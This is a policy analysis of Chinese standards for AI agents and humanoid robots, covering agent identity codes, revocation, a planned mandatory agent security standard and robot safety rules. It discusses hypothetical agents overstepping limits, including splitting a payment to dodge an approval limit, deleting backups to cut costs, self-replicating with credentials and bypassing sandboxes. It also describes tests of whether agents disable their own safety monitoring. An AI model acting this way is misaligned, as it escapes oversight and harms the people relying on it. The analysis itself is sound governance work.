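The property manager from the earlier example tells her assistant to have the air conditioner in one fifth-floor meeting room repaired on Saturday morning. The assistant finds the repair firm's agent and passes on the job. The repair agent then asks a third agent, which runs the building's control system, to cut the power. The repair agent still has permission from an earlier job to switch off the whole floor, and it requests that because it is simpler. The power cut ruins a freezer full of samples in a laboratory down the corridor.

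All three agents have valid codes, and nobody has tampered with a message. Their logs might look like this:

| Agent | What its log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's assistant | An order to repair the air conditioner in one room | The later request to the building |
| Repair firm's agent | A repair job, and a request to cut power to the fifth floor | The reason for choosing the whole floor |
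| Building's control agent | A valid request from an agent with access to the floor | The manager and the limits of her order |

If agents have reliable identities, the building's owner can tell at once which one requested the power cut and which company to call. Otherwise, the owner might spend days finding out whether the request came from the repair firm or from a criminal using its name.

Responsibility is less clear. The manager can say that she asked for work in only one room. The repair firm can say that nobody told its agent about the laboratory, and that the building's owner had given the agent access to the floor. The owner can say that the control agent correctly checked that access. An investigator could settle much of this by comparing the three logs, but only if the companies hand them over and the entries share a task number. Otherwise it may be hard to show that the order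 for one room and the power cut to a whole floor were part of the same job.

A better system would prevent the accident. The assistant could attach a short statement, signed with its own key, that the job concerns one room on Saturday morning. The repair agent would have to pass the statement on unchanged. The control agent would then allow only what both the statement and the repair agent's permissions cover, which is one room. If the repair required a larger power cut, the repair agent would have to go back to the manager, who could ask the building's owner.

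The statement should contain only the task and its limits. Passing on the manager's whole conversation with her assistant would help an investigator, but it would also give a repair firm and a building operator information they don't need.

### Chinese proposals abroad

In one test in the China Mobile draft by Han and colleagues, the tester gives several agents a joint task, simulates a mistaken operation and checks whether the logs identify the decision-maker and the command that triggered the operation. Another test checks whether an agent's records include session numbers, user identifiers and times to the millisecond.

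The draft's metrics cover the model itself, its interactions, its operation over time, and basic security. Each metric is a pass rate, so an agent that passes 46 of 50 cases scores 92%. A case fails if the agent doesn't respond in time.

Some of the metrics cover more than identity. One tests whether an agent keeps to its main objectives and constraints during a long, multi-stage task, which is close to the problem of an agent that strays without being attacked. Another checks whether an agent that can modify its own prompts and code has disabled its safety monitoring after 100 rounds. Both could be useful in a standard on loss of control.

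The draft has little authority for now because it is an individual submission that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted. It expires on 6 January 2027. Huawei staff led a similar submission in February. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses registration, discovery, connection across domains and access control, which are much the same topics as in GB/Z 185. 马 reports that Huawei also helped to draft the Chinese series.

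China also announced a global cooperation initiative on mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability among agents at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. 王 and 萧 describe its aim as promoting international standards for agents that work together. Such an initiative doesn't oblige any company to change its product. The English translation of GB/Z 185, released at the same conference, may matter more because engineers can use it. According to 宜, Russian and Arabic versions are due to follow, and promotion is planned in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

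SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to the international standards bodies. The translations fit that prediction. Besides a shared format, an identity system that crosses borders would need services in other countries to learn when a Chinese provider revokes an agent's code and to be willing to act on that decision.

### What an identity adds to control

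Besides tracing, the main benefit of giving an agent an identity is that the identity can be withdrawn. GB/Z 185 provides for suspending, reactivating and revoking it. Suspension is particularly useful because a provider could act on a reasonable suspicion without permanently taking the agent out of service.

Withdrawing an identity doesn't switch the agent off, though. The program keeps running on its server and can still use any system that doesn't check codes. Even a system that does check them may not block the agent immediately. If the building's control agent verifies credentials only once a day, a revoked repair agent could keep its access until the next check. MIIT's explanation doesn't specify who can order a revocation or how quickly it must take effect. Revocation is therefore useful alongside a stop control that the agent can't reach, but not as a replacement for one.

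Software is also easy to copy. If an agent copied itself to another server along with its credentials, two programs would share one identity, and a log might not show which had acted. TC260's 2025 framework warned about self-replication, so this should concern the drafters. Keeping the secret key in separate hardware, where the agent can use it but not read it, would make the copy much less useful.

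An agent can also change while its code stays the same. A supplier might replace the underlying model overnight, leaving partners who trusted the agent to deal with a system that behaves differently. According to 王 and 萧, Yang Xiaofang, a security expert at Alibaba, told the Shanghai conference that companies now have to manage agents that keep changing and should therefore analyse their behaviour. That seems right, because an alarm for unusual power cuts would have protected the building's owner better than another check of the repair agent's credentials.

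Groups of agents pose a harder problem than single agents. Jin Yaochu, a professor at Westlake University, warned at the conference that unpredictable dangers may emerge when many agents work together. Jeff Wu, a research engineer at Anthropic, said that human drivers cause accidents but pose no systemic risk of all steering into pedestrians at once, whereas a single update to the AI software in cars could quickly cause large-scale failures. Giving each agent its own identity code wouldn't prevent such failures if thousands of agents ran on the same model.

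Agents can cause this harm without a faulty update or a plot. Suppose electricity gets cheaper at midnight and 2,000 building agents each respond by starting 500 kilowatts of cooling at that moment. Together they add one gigawatt of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Every agent has stayed within its permissions and would pass every identity check.

Han and colleagues propose a test for collusion in which the tester plants an instruction to collude in the agents' shared memory and checks whether the system blocks the result. The building agents have no such instruction and may never have exchanged a message. To catch them, someone would have to monitor their combined demand and have the power to limit it. An identity code would help that person contact the owners, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

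## Which agent safety rules are becoming mandatory?

Nearly every agent document described so far is voluntary, but this is starting to change. On 27 June 2026 China's standards administration approved a project to write a mandatory security standard for agents. On 6 November MIIT added checks on built-in agents to the approval process for phones and similar devices. Neither step has yet produced a public rule aimed at loss of control.

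### The May 2026 policy

The main Chinese policy on agents is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents. The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued them on 8 May. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions guidelines, and lawyers writing on Mondaq classify them as a policy document. They set out what regulators want from companies but are not legally binding.

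The ministries want to promote the use of agents as well as control them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the Opinions to a State Council target for adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. In it, a CAC official says agents' autonomy and broad permissions have brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

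The Opinions sort the risks into three groups. Intrinsic risks arise in the agent system itself, for example from poisoned data or a tampered algorithm. Supply chain risks come from the models, software interfaces and add-on tools that a developer obtains from others. Application risks arise when people use agents for automated attacks, fraud or false information.

The intrinsic group includes "operational loss of control", a phrase from a Reuters report that Outlook India relayed. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation posted on a security blog, has "operational instability" in what is probably the same place. Neither version defines the term. It appears alongside privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities, so it could cover an ordinary malfunction as well as an agent that resists correction.

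Lawyers writing on Mondaq define loss of control more fully, as an agent persistently departing from its function and authority while it runs. The cause may be an attack, a drifting goal or a badly designed reward. In one of their examples, an agent told to cut costs deletes a company's backups. Their definition is close to the strict sense of the term, though the ministries may have meant something looser.

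According to Outlook India, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. If a shop's agent ordered 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 10, the developer's software would have to detect the unusual order, pause the agent, stop the payment and cancel anything that had already gone through. Recovery is often the hardest part because the supplier may have already shipped the paper.

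However, "must" may be too strong, because in the translation these four abilities appear in a passage on research into better tools for building agents. The passage reads like a goal for the industry, and an inspector would struggle to enforce it against a particular developer.

The passage on users is clearer, and distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Even when the agent decides alone, it must stay within what the user authorised, and the user has a right to know about the decision and keeps the final say. The ministries don't specify which decisions belong in which category. The category matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as selling someone's shares, because the user's final say means little afterwards.

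The Opinions grade agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive fields and key industries, the CAC and sector regulators will decide which uses to open to agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls of faulty products. For low-risk uses such as entertainment and routine office work, the ministries rely on self-testing, reporting, checks by app stores and industry self-regulation. But one general-purpose agent can do both kinds of work, which makes it hard to grade. The office agent that split a payment to avoid its approval limit would probably have counted as low-risk before it began handling payments.

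The industry pledge of November 2026 falls under self-regulation. CAICT describes it as a way to carry out the Opinions, according to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》，抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为*.

The ministries also call for a full system of agent standards, covering everything from data exchange to security and quality evaluation. They support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public safety. Seven weeks later, the standards administration approved a broader mandatory standard for agents offered to the public in any field.

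### What is known about the mandatory standard

The project appears first in a list of 29 mandatory standards that 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, sent to government departments. The press reported it about a month later.

| Item | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese title | 《智能体应用安全基本要求》 | 国家标准委 |
| Official English title | General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application | 国家标准委 |
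| Plan number | 20263116-Q-252 | 国家标准委 |
| Responsible bodies | The CAC, which entrusts the work to TC260 | 国家标准委 |
| Lead drafters | China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT-CC | 国家标准委 |
| Scope | Agent products and services offered to the public | 宜 |
| Time allowed | 18 months, which runs to late December 2027 | 国家标准委 |
| Public text | None known by early November 2026 | – |

WG9's spring agenda included two agent projects, and the mandatory standard's English title matches the one that SESEC listed as a draft. This suggests that the draft became the mandatory standard and that the drafters probably had a text about three months before the formal approval.

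That text is not public, and news coverage is not a reliable guide to its clauses. 宜 lists leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and deviation from the user's intention as threats that justify a standard, but the drafters might not write a requirement for each. 宜 also reports that they aim to turn broad red lines into technical requirements that a tester can check. This is sensible, but deviation from intention will be much harder to test than a permission setting.

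The notice gives the drafters 18 months, the longest period for any project on its list, which also includes woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. If they take the full 18 months, they will finish just as the 70% adoption target falls due. Suppliers would then have to change agents that a large part of the public already uses.

### From a guide to a mandatory standard

A mandatory standard binds even suppliers that signed no pledge, but only for the products it covers. A standard for public products would probably exclude an agent that a bank builds for its own staff and a model that a laboratory is still testing. Yet some of the officials' most serious concerns are about models at the testing stage. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to Outlook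 India.

The mandatory standard would also change how compliance is checked. Companies largely assess themselves under TC260's guides, but 宜 expects the mandatory standard to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. Market access could mean that an agent must pass a test before release, but no official notice describes such a test yet.

MIIT's notice of 6 November shows how a mandatory agent safety rule might work. It covers "agent terminals", which are phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. These devices need a network access licence. IT之家 (2026) reports in *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* that testing for the licence must now include whether the agent works properly with the device. Developers are to strengthen their management of permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. The devices must also be assessed for fraud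 risks.

A manufacturer that wants to upgrade an agent on phones already in use must send MIIT a plan and, afterwards, a report. It can formally offer the upgraded service only after MIIT has organised an expert review. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) adds that CAICT and testing bodies will keep a register of agent versions and the devices they suit. The register partly addresses the problem of an agent changing while its identity code stays the same. The notice refers to upgrades sent to the device online "and by other means", so it is unclear whether a supplier that replaces the model on its own server must also report.

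The notice also gives some force to GB/Z 185, the guidance series on connecting agents. Under the notice, agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code, using the series as a reference, even before SAMR's planned mandatory standard for the codes is in place.

Under the Standardization Law, a supplier that breached the mandatory standard could no longer lawfully offer the agent. The size of any fine is less clear, since the project notice contains no penalties. For agents on phones, MIIT requires app stores to give the developer of an unverified agent a deadline to correct the problem, or to remove the agent. Removal works well for a commercial assistant but has little effect on an open-source agent that people have already downloaded from elsewhere.

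Courts can also act without a new standard. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe an unfair competition case over an open-source chatbot that could read and control other apps through a phone's system permissions. The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the developer, on an interim basis, to stop offering the software. On the lawyers' reading, the court required "dual authorisation" for an agent, from both the user and the app it controls.

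MIIT's notice contains much the same idea. App developers are to declare by electronic signature whether they consent to agents using their apps, and agents may not force their way into an app without that consent. China is therefore closer to an enforceable rule on which apps agents may enter than to one requiring agents to stop when users tell them to. Commercial interests probably explain part of this, because an app company loses business when someone else's agent takes over its customers.

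### Would it be the first of its kind?

Brian Tse, head of the AI safety and governance group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the proposed standard would be the world's first of its kind. 宜 calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security, a narrower claim that is easier to test.

Voluntary documents on the subject already exist, including the China Software Industry Association's 2025 standard. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. According to Mondaq, it calls for human approval of high-risk, irreversible or unusual actions, and advises companies not to give an agent more access than the person it works for has. Singapore's voluntary framework is more helpful than the translated Opinions on which actions a person should approve.

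The United States, by contrast, is supporting industry-led standards for AI agents through a programme described in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). When the programme began in February, NIST (2026) was still seeking public comment on agent security and identity.

Mondaq's survey found that most countries have no law written specifically for agents and rely on policies and guidance. This supports Tse's claim, though some countries may have such a law, and a general AI law can bind an agent's supplier without mentioning agents. Tse is probably right if he means that China will have the first mandatory national standard written for agent security, but another government could still publish one first, before the end of 2027.

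Being first also matters to China for reasons other than safety. 宜 presents the project as a way to gain influence over international rules. It is the only one of the 29 projects for which the standards administration has commissioned an English version. Other countries might adopt an early standard because they find it useful, but they can't judge that until they see the requirements.

### Rules now, or later?

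The case for acting now starts with how fast agents are spreading through industry, which 宜 says is faster than expected. According to 赖 and 黄, former MIIT chief engineer Zhao Zhiguo says a flaw in one agent could set off a chain reaction across networks and industries. He wants standards and certification soon, stricter management of high-risk agents, and clear responsibility for those who develop, deploy and run them. Without such rules, it is hard to say who is responsible for a contract that an agent signed by itself.

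Competition is another reason to make safety rules mandatory. A company whose agent asks the user before every large payment may lose customers to a rival whose agent pays without asking. A mandatory rule applies to both companies, while a pledge leaves that pressure in place. But the pressure also makes rules harder to enforce, which was CSET's concern about the generative AI standard.

The best argument for waiting to write a mandatory standard is that nobody yet knows what a normal agent will look like. Wang Zhiqin, a deputy head of CAICT, told a Beijing conference in July that the network of connected agents was at an early, exploratory stage in its technology, standards and business models (祝, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). She wasn't arguing against a mandatory standard, but her description shows the risk of writing one now. The drafters could choose a test that suits today's phone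 assistants but is of little use for assessing agents that work in groups for days. A supplier could then pass the test and see no need for further safety work.

In 祝's report, Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of CESI, treats the same rapid change as a reason to set boundaries early. He defends the agent connection standards as a way to do that while agents are becoming more autonomous and starting to act in the physical world. His institute helps write these standards, so he is unlikely to recommend delay, but his point is a good one. Adding an external stop control costs a developer much less while designing an agent than after thousands of businesses have built their work around it.

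In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its regulation on generative AI, and several major products came out after it took effect that August, according to Outlook India. It is largely too late to hold agents back in the same way, because phone assistants and programs like OpenClaw were in wide use before the drafting of the mandatory standard was approved. Waiting for the technology to settle would leave them under voluntary rules in the meantime.

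A mandatory standard could now protect users' ability to stop an agent, limit its spending and find out what it did, because these needs will hardly change with the next model. Methods for detecting an agent that hides its abilities or drifts from its task are still changing, so TC260 could put them in practice guides and revise those every few months, provided that the mandatory standard requires suppliers to use the current version.

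## What do the humanoid and embodied robot standards cover?

China is moving towards binding rules for robots, as it did earlier for software agents. On 2 December 2026 MIIT invited comments on nine proposed mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). MIIT has only proposed starting these projects, so they are a stage behind the mandatory agent standard. China also has six finished national standards for humanoids, but they are voluntary and take effect in April 2027. The material published so far deals mostly with robots that fail, perform poorly or mislead their owners, and much less with robots that work perfectly but do something nobody wanted.

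### MIIT/TC8 and the industry behind it

MIIT set up its committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, MIIT/TC8, on 26 December 2025. The committee writes standards for the industry under MIIT's authority, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee, and the Chinese Institute of Electronics runs its secretariat. More than half of the 76 members come from companies, all Chinese-owned. The vice-chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, whose companies are among the leading humanoid makers.

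SESEC expects the new committee to compete with SC42, which already had projects on embodied AI. CESI works with both. One of its engineers, Sun Chuanxing, is a deputy secretary-general of TC8 and the main contact for SC42's working group on embodied intelligence.

The industry had grown quickly without common specifications. More than 140 Chinese makers released over 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to MIIT figures in Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). A company that makes hands or sensors may have to adapt its product for each customer. Peng gives touch sensors as an example in 陈's *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* (2026). The industry has no standard approach to them, though he found that nearly 80% of the factory jobs that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend heavily on touch.

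Quality also varies between units of the same product. Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot company 星动纪元, told the same reporter about a batch in which several robots walked badly. After a long search, the company traced the problem to a worker who had applied glue poorly while assembling the motors.

Manufacturers mostly want standards that help them sell robots that work. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) quotes Peng calling standardisation "an accelerator for industrial implementation". Two of the committee's leaders, Liang Liang and Jiang Lei, put safety first in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026). They wanted standards on batteries and hardware, and rules on when a robot may decide alone and when a person should intervene. The committee has not published anything yet on robot autonomy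 and human intervention, the subject closest to loss of control.

### The six parts of the 2026 standard system

TC8 released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition) on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped write it. It is a plan for which standards China needs, not a standard that robots can comply with. The committee also published a list of 52 priority standards, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*.

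The first large group of finished standards came from a project that predates the committee. The authorities approved work on national technical requirements for humanoids in spring 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). The market regulator announced the six resulting standards in October 2026. Five cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and handling objects. The sixth covers a simulation platform where robots from different makers face the same virtual tests, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

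The table gives one example standard for each part of the system. It sorts the standards by subject because other committees are writing several of them.

| Part | What it covers | Example | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational and common | Terms and general rules | General part of the humanoid technical requirements | Published October 2026 | Beijing Daily |
| Brain-inspired intelligence and computing | Data, and the training and running of models | Requirements for embodied large-model systems | Draft for comment, early 2026 | SESEC |
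| Limbs and components | Torsos, arms, legs, hands and sensors | General requirements for interconnection systems | Proposed June 2026 | Xinhua |
| Complete machines and systems | Whole robots and their system software | Motion control requirements | Published October 2026 | Beijing Daily |
| Applications | Development, use and maintenance in particular settings | Robots in electrical substations | Proposed June 2026 | Xinhua |
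| Safety and ethics | The whole life of the robot | Mechanical safety requirements | Proposed December 2026 | Xinhua |

The substation project shows why buyers want standards for particular settings. Wheeled and tracked robots already inspect substations, but Xinhua reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. Legged robots might be able to reach them. The proposed standard would give grid companies common technical requirements and tests, so they wouldn't have to rely on a maker's demonstration.

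In August MIIT consulted on a draft national guide with the same six fields. According to Xinhua, the draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. That is a lot for an industry whose products change so fast, and a numerical target probably encourages standards bodies to favor subjects on which companies already agree.

### Safety projects and their stages

TC8, which has a working group for safety (WG6), presented its safety framework at a standards week held from 14 to 17 July 2026. Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat described the framework to 杨 (2026). It combines "active" and "passive" safety and covers research, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement. It aims to let people identify risks, constrain the robot's behaviour, trace responsibility and keep governance going.

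Yin didn't define active and passive safety, but the terms presumably mean something similar to what carmakers mean by them. Brakes that prevent a crash are active safety, while an airbag that reduces injury is passive. For a robot, active safety would include slowing down near a person, and passive safety might include soft padding or a limit on how hard an arm can push.

The table lists the main safety projects, along with attempts to grade robots by ability.

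| Project | Body | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control, including speed near people | National standards administration | Recommended | Published, in force 1 April 2027 |
| Electrical safety and mechanical safety | MIIT | Mandatory | Proposed December 2026 |
| Ethical design | MIIT | Mandatory | Proposed December 2026 |
| Trustworthiness of embodied intelligence | SC42 | Guidance | Drafting, early 2026 |
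| Grading of embodied intelligence | SC42 | Guidance | Cancelled |
| Grading of humanoid capability | MIIT | Subject in a draft guide | Consultation ended 23 September 2026 |
| Lifecycle management of humanoids | TC8 | Industry standard | Draft reported June 2026 |
| Interaction safety for industrial embodied AI | TC260 | Suggested title | Research report, March 2026 |

The clearest safety rule in the finished standards is that a humanoid near people should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. Beijing Daily calls this a "red line" but also describes it as a suggested maximum. The standards are recommended, according to the trade site RFID世界网 (2026), so the limit is not binding by itself.

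None of the 13 embodied AI projects in SESEC's list mentions emergency stops, collision force or remote control in its title. The proposed mechanical safety standard would be the natural place for rules on emergency stops and collision force, while a rule on remote control could fit under either safety or cybersecurity. Until MIIT publishes a draft, nobody outside the process can say whether it will include any of these.

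In December 2025 Jiang Lei named the classification of intelligence as one of the most prominent gaps in the field, in Global Times' *China’s MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots* (2025). SC42 had a project on this, but SESEC lists it as cancelled and gives no reason. MIIT's August draft later included a system for grading capability. A capability grade may not help much with control, however, because a very capable robot, one that can fold a shirt, climb stairs and open a jar, may do each of these only when someone tells it to. A grade for how much a robot may decide without asking would be more useful for safety.

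Of the nine mandatory proposals, the one on ethical design has the most detailed public description. While running, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a machine, and intimate physical contact would need the user's active consent. The standard would ban designs that encourage emotional dependence and require a one-touch way to turn off a robot's emotional mode, according to Xinhua. It would also require owners' data to be unrecoverable once the robot is scrapped. These protections are sensible for lonely customers with companion robots but do little for people who work beside machines that move heavy boxes.

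Each mandatory standards project has 18 months for development, according to 72news.ru (2026), which relays the Russian agency RIA Novosti. If the authorities approved the projects in January 2027, the drafters would finish around July 2028. By then China will have many more humanoids in use. The country made over 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

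Eighteen months is also about how long a humanoid robot stays competitive. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI (众擎), told Chen it was one or two years at most. A mandatory standard that specified a type of sensor or model could be out of date by the time it took effect. Limits on speed, force and stopping distance should last longer, because people's vulnerability to injury won't change.

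China can build on GB/T 20867.1-2024, which sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Those robots usually run preset programs behind fences, but the newer standards must cover robots that plan their own movements and work in the same space as people.

### Identity numbers and the robot's life

TC8 led the creation of a platform that opened in Beijing in June 2026 to track humanoids from design to recycling. A draft lifecycle standard would give every humanoid a 29-character identity number, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

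| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | The individual robot |

The structure would be useful in a recall. If a faulty knee joint made one model fall over, the maker could find every affected robot from the first 12 characters and use the rest of the number to contact each owner. Without a register, the maker might not know where a robot went after its second sale.

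The scheme seems to have expanded quickly. By August the platform had issued identities to more than 28,000 robots, according to a report printed alongside 杨's interview. At least about 12,000 of the 40,000 robots made in the first half of the year still had none. The proposed ethics standard could cover the rest by requiring every robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

As with an agent's identity code, however, the number would stay the same if the maker replaced the software. An investigator would need to know which model the robot was running at the time of an accident and who had last changed it. Han Kun lawyers writing on Mondaq recommend keeping records of the model and agent versions, the main inputs, any human intervention and the device's feedback. As publicly described, the identity number doesn't include a software version, although the platform could store one separately.

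TC8 also plans an accident database. This could be one of the committee's more valuable projects if makers have to report near misses as well as injuries. If one robot stops ten centimetres from someone's face, the next might hit someone. Yin did not say who would have to report or who could read the results.

### A warehouse robot and a person it doesn't see

A robot with good average accuracy can still fail in a real building. For example, a humanoid that its maker tested in a well-lit warehouse with tidy shelves might have to carry crates at 1 metre per second down an aisle where a lamp has failed and a worker in a grey jacket is crouching next to a pallet. An article on Mondaq by the law firm Han Kun uses much the same conditions to make this point.

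The error starts in perception. The vision model labels the worker as part of the pallet. The new national standard for decision-making and planning asks for at least 95% accuracy when a robot extracts and combines information, which sounds high. If that figure applied to recognising people, a robot that passed 200 workers in a shift could miss ten of them and still meet it. (The public description doesn't say how the figure applies to people.)

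A second sensor might catch the mistake. The lawyers recommend that a robot enter a predetermined safe state when its sensors give conflicting readings, rather than keep relying on the model's guesses. This works only if the robot's software treats the conflict as a warning. If the software simply used the camera's reading over the laser's, the robot would keep operating.

The wrong label then leads to a dangerous route. The planner's input shows a pallet in an otherwise empty aisle, so it plots a path that passes 20 centimetres from the supposed pallet at full speed. This would be reasonable if the label were correct. The same error also stops the recommended limit of 0.5 metres per second from taking effect if the robot's software applies it only near people, because the software has not detected anyone.

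Motion control doesn't correct the error either. Under the motion control standard, a robot updates its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculates its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. These rates help it keep its balance and follow a path accurately, but in this case the path is wrong, and the robot is following it when the worker stands up.

The robot needs a limit that doesn't depend on the vision model. A separate scanner could measure the distance to the nearest object, whatever that object is, and send the measurement to a simple safety controller that the planner can't override. The controller might slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second when anything comes within 1.5 metres, and stop it at 0.4 metres. For the same reason, Mondaq's lawyers recommend limits on speed, force and space that don't depend on the model.

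The robot has to slow down first because its stopping distance increases with speed. That distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. Assume a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop, which is slightly too far. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs about 0.16 metres.

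The worker is safer, but the warehouse's work slows because the robot will now also slow down for real pallets and stop in narrow aisles. A manager with orders to ship may want to shrink the safety zone. A mandatory standard would help if it stopped makers from offering a setting that allows this.

People react too slowly to replace the controller. If a colleague takes one second to notice the danger and press an emergency button, the robot travels another metre. TC260's *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), the research report on industrial embodied AI, warns that virtual fences and emergency buttons leave a gap of milliseconds when a machine makes a sudden autonomous movement.

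Humanoids can also fall over. Cutting the power to a factory arm usually leaves it where it is, but a two-legged robot without power may collapse on the person the stop was meant to protect. A safe stop has to keep the robot balanced or lower it gently, so some of the control software must keep working during the emergency. The mechanical safety standard therefore needs more than the stop button used on industrial robots.

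### A machine that fails, or a system that leaves its task?

Everything in the warehouse example so far is a fault. Now suppose the robot sees perfectly, but it has to move 300 crates by six o'clock and keeps slowing down because workers walk through its aisle. It stacks crates across the entrance, blocking a fire exit. The workers go another way, and the robot finishes early without touching anyone or exceeding a speed limit.

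The safety controller would not detect a problem. Preventing this would require limits on where the robot may leave things, a log that links its actions to its task, and a supervisor with some reason to check. This is the physical equivalent of the office agent that split a payment to avoid an approval limit.

Few of the public robot texts deal with this kind of behaviour. Liang told 陈 that the safety part of the system covers the robot's body, its networks and data, its intelligent behaviour, and ethics. "Intelligent behaviour" and the July framework's aim of constraining behaviour could well cover a robot that leaves its task, but these are only headings. SC42's project on trustworthiness might also cover the subject, but only its title is public.

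TC260's research report comes closest. It describes an automated vehicle whose reward, the score it is trained to maximise, is badly designed. The vehicle may then treat hitting a shelf as an acceptable way to avoid an obstacle, even though nothing in it has broken and nobody has attacked it. The same report has a section on "loss of control" when people and robots work together, but its main case is an arm that accelerates unexpectedly and crushes a worker, which can happen without the robot resisting correction.

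The report suggests standards for algorithms, models and interaction. The interaction standard would cover adjusting a robot's permissions to the situation and rehearsing operations in simulation before the robot carries them out. A rehearsal might well reveal the blocked fire exit if the simulation included the exit. However, the report, which is not binding, recommends starting with standards for cybersecurity and data security.

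Framework 3.0 has a similar split. Its entries on embodied AI concern faulty perception, bad decisions, emotional dependence and failures that spread through groups of robots. Among the robot standards, perception has its own national standard, and the ethics proposal covers emotional dependence. Failures across a fleet have less coverage, though TC260's research report gives an example in which dust disrupts the laser navigation of many warehouse robots at once and halts the whole site. The framework lists models that break rules to finish a task separately, among the risks of AI in general. A robot that runs on such a model would bring that risk into the warehouse, but no published robot project addresses it by name.

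International guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence, which Chinese organisers began drafting in July 2026, could connect autonomous planning with functional safety, meaning that a protective function such as a brake works when needed. Both are planned subjects, along with trustworthy ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government. A useful guideline would specify which functions must keep working when the planner is at fault. No draft has appeared, and such guidelines wouldn't bind manufacturers.

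It is still reasonable to start with ordinary faults. According to an article in the same newspaper as 杨's interview, most robots recognise an object and then perform a preset action, and a soft object or a slight slip can make them fail. For the next year or two, a person is more likely to be hurt by a falling robot than by a clever one. A robot is also easier to stop than a software agent, because it runs on a battery and is in one place, where someone can walk up to it and switch it off.

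That advantage weakens as robots improve and as companies run them in fleets. If one model in a data centre plans the work of 200 robots, switching off one robot leaves the other 199 following the same plan. A stop control for the fleet would have to reach the shared planner and make each robot stop safely if it lost its connection. Yin told 杨 that the field sometimes changes from week to week, so a committee that waits until robots are ingenious will probably act too late.

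### The seven requirements

The robot texts touch on all seven requirements, but several of the entries below are plans or proposals without a public draft.

| Requirement | What the robot texts offer | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tests of walking, grasping and planning, and a simulation platform | Tests for a robot that breaks rules to finish its task |
| Permission limits | A recommended speed near people | Limits on where a robot may go and what it may move |
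| Human approval | User confirmation of intimate contact (proposed) | Which decisions at work a person must make |
| Monitoring | Identity numbers and the lifecycle platform | Records of why the robot acted |
| A means of stopping | A switch for emotional mode (proposed), possibly more in the mechanical safety standard | A stop that keeps a humanoid from falling and works across a fleet |
| Incident response | A planned accident database | Who must report, and whether near misses count |
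| Thresholds | A planned market access system based on built-in safety | The results that would keep a robot off the market |

Capability tests are the most developed part of these standards, and most of the tests measure how well a robot works. A humanoid should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion control part, told Beijing Daily that such figures are minimum requirements. A factory can use them to decide whether a robot is worth buying, but they don't measure whether the robot will keep to its job.

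The planned market access system could matter most, because a regulator can require tests before a robot leaves the factory. TC8 wants "red line" standards to support the system, according to 杨. The simulation platform would be a good place to start. It could include tests with the crouching worker and the fire exit, and a robot that failed either one would stay in the factory until its maker fixed it.

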